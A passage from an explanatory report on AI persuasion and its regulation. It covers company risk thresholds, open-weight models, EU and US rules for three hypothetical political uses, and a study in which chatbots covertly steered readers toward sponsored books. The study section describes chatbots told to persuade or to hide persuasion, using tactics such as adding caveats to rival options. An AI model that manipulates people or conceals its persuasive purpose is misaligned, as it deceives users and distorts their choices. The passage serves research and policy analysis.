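Such a test covers only the version tested, used in the way the testers chose, so a reassuring result before release can be out of date within months. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a version of GPT-4o released seven months later was more persuasive, and so were models that selected among candidate replies, a method OpenAI's test did not include.

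In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in this way, and it now relies on its usage policies and on investigations of misuse. The change is defensible because the harm depends heavily on how many people an operator can reach, which a laboratory test doesn't measure. But a company can investigate only what happens on its own service, and four months later OpenAI released two open-weight models that anyone can run elsewhere.

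Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the expected result. Few of the effects measured so far would obviously qualify, since most fade and reach few people. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to assess the risk of harmful manipulation.

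### Open-weight models

An operator who runs an open-weight model on private computers has no account that a company could close, and no company sees the prompts. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite data showing that open models accounted for about a third of all use in late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. They also tested how well released models change one another's opinions, and found that training models to resist cut the shifts by up to 62%. That training does not prevent anyone from using a model to persuade people.

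The law still applies to these operators. The European Commission points out that open-source systems are not exempt from the disclosure duties. A developer who publishes only a model, not a working system, has no such duty, so the duty falls on whoever turns the model into a chatbot. To enforce it, regulators have to find that person without the records that let OpenAI identify the Chinese monitoring projects.

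### Three cases under the rules

A party might put a chatbot on its website that introduces itself as the party's AI assistant and argues for its candidate. In the EU, that introduction satisfies the disclosure duty, but the party needs explicit consent to store what visitors reveal about their politics, and the chatbot will count as high-risk from December 2027. If the party later uses the stored opinions to target online advertisements, it breaks the advertising regulation. In the United States the chatbot is legal, and the strictest rules it faces may be those of the company that supplies the model. OpenAI's policy would forbid it, while Anthropic's would allow it as long as it did not target individuals.

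In the next case, a political consultancy runs a forum account under a human name. Its software infers users' age, religion and politics from their old posts and picks arguments to match. In the EU, the consultancy breaks the disclosure duty and almost certainly the GDPR. If its messages count as political advertising, it also breaks the targeting rules. The AI Act's ban could apply too if the deception is harmful enough. In California, the consultancy breaks the bot law if it is trying to influence an election, but perhaps not if it is arguing about a gas heater rule. Each company's policy forbids at least part of the scheme, but a consultancy that uses an open-weight model hasn't agreed to any of those policies. The account breaks more rules than the party's chatbot and is much harder to detect.

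In the last case, an organisation keeps a database of citizens' names, claims and reasons, and contacts nobody. The disclosure duties and advertising limits don't apply. If a European party owns the database, the GDPR is the main restraint, and software that only analyses the entries is probably covered by the exception to the AI Act's high-risk category for elections. If a European government used such records to assess the risk posed by people entering the country, its system would fall under a separate high-risk category for migration, unless it was used solely for national security, which the Act does not cover.

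An American political party could keep most of this data freely, but the Privacy Act of 1974 formally restricts federal agencies. They may not keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person authorises it, or the records belong to an authorised law enforcement activity. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it does not cover foreign students on visas, whose posts the Catch and Revoke programme reviews.

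### Whether labels reduce influence

The party's chatbot complies with most of these rules because it identifies itself. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether disclosure protects people from a chatbot that is trying to sell them something. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

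Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no bias.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
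| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Switching from search to chat made little difference to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but that share more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The warning and labels reduced the share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The published standard errors give a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, so the labels may have helped somewhat. The comparison is a little weaker because the researchers tested the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled version in February. Even a fall of 12.5 points would leave the labelled chatbot far more effective than the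 search page.

The labels may have failed because they identified the sponsored books but not how the chatbot presented the others. It added caveats to unsponsored books or described them flatly, and these two tactics were the most strongly associated with its success. A political assistant could do the same by listing a favoured candidate's achievements and casting doubt on each of the rival's.

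The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to elections. Choosing a cheap book involves no party loyalty, and participants had agreed not to look up the books elsewhere. They also had to choose a book from a list the chatbot supplied. A voter usually knows the main candidates and hears from both sides. The closest political equivalent is a voter who asks an assistant about an obscure local race or ballot measure.

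The result for hidden persuasion is more likely to apply to politics, because it agrees with political evidence. Concealment made the book chatbot less effective, and Kalla and colleagues' covert assistant also had a much smaller effect than an open conversation. The evidence on warnings conflicts. Political experiments have found that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive purpose makes it less persuasive, but a similar warning had no clear effect in the book experiment. The EU's duty for chatbots mainly requires disclosing that the speaker is a machine, and does not require a warning about its persuasive purpose.

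Salvi and colleagues therefore suggest that outsiders audit the instructions a company gives its chatbot. In politics, an auditor could compare those instructions with the chatbot's answers about each candidate. From December 2027, EU authorities will be able to demand technical documentation for a chatbot sold as a campaign tool, which counts as high-risk. A general assistant secretly instructed to favour one candidate should also count as high-risk, but its developer declares what the system is for and would have a strong reason not to mention that purpose.
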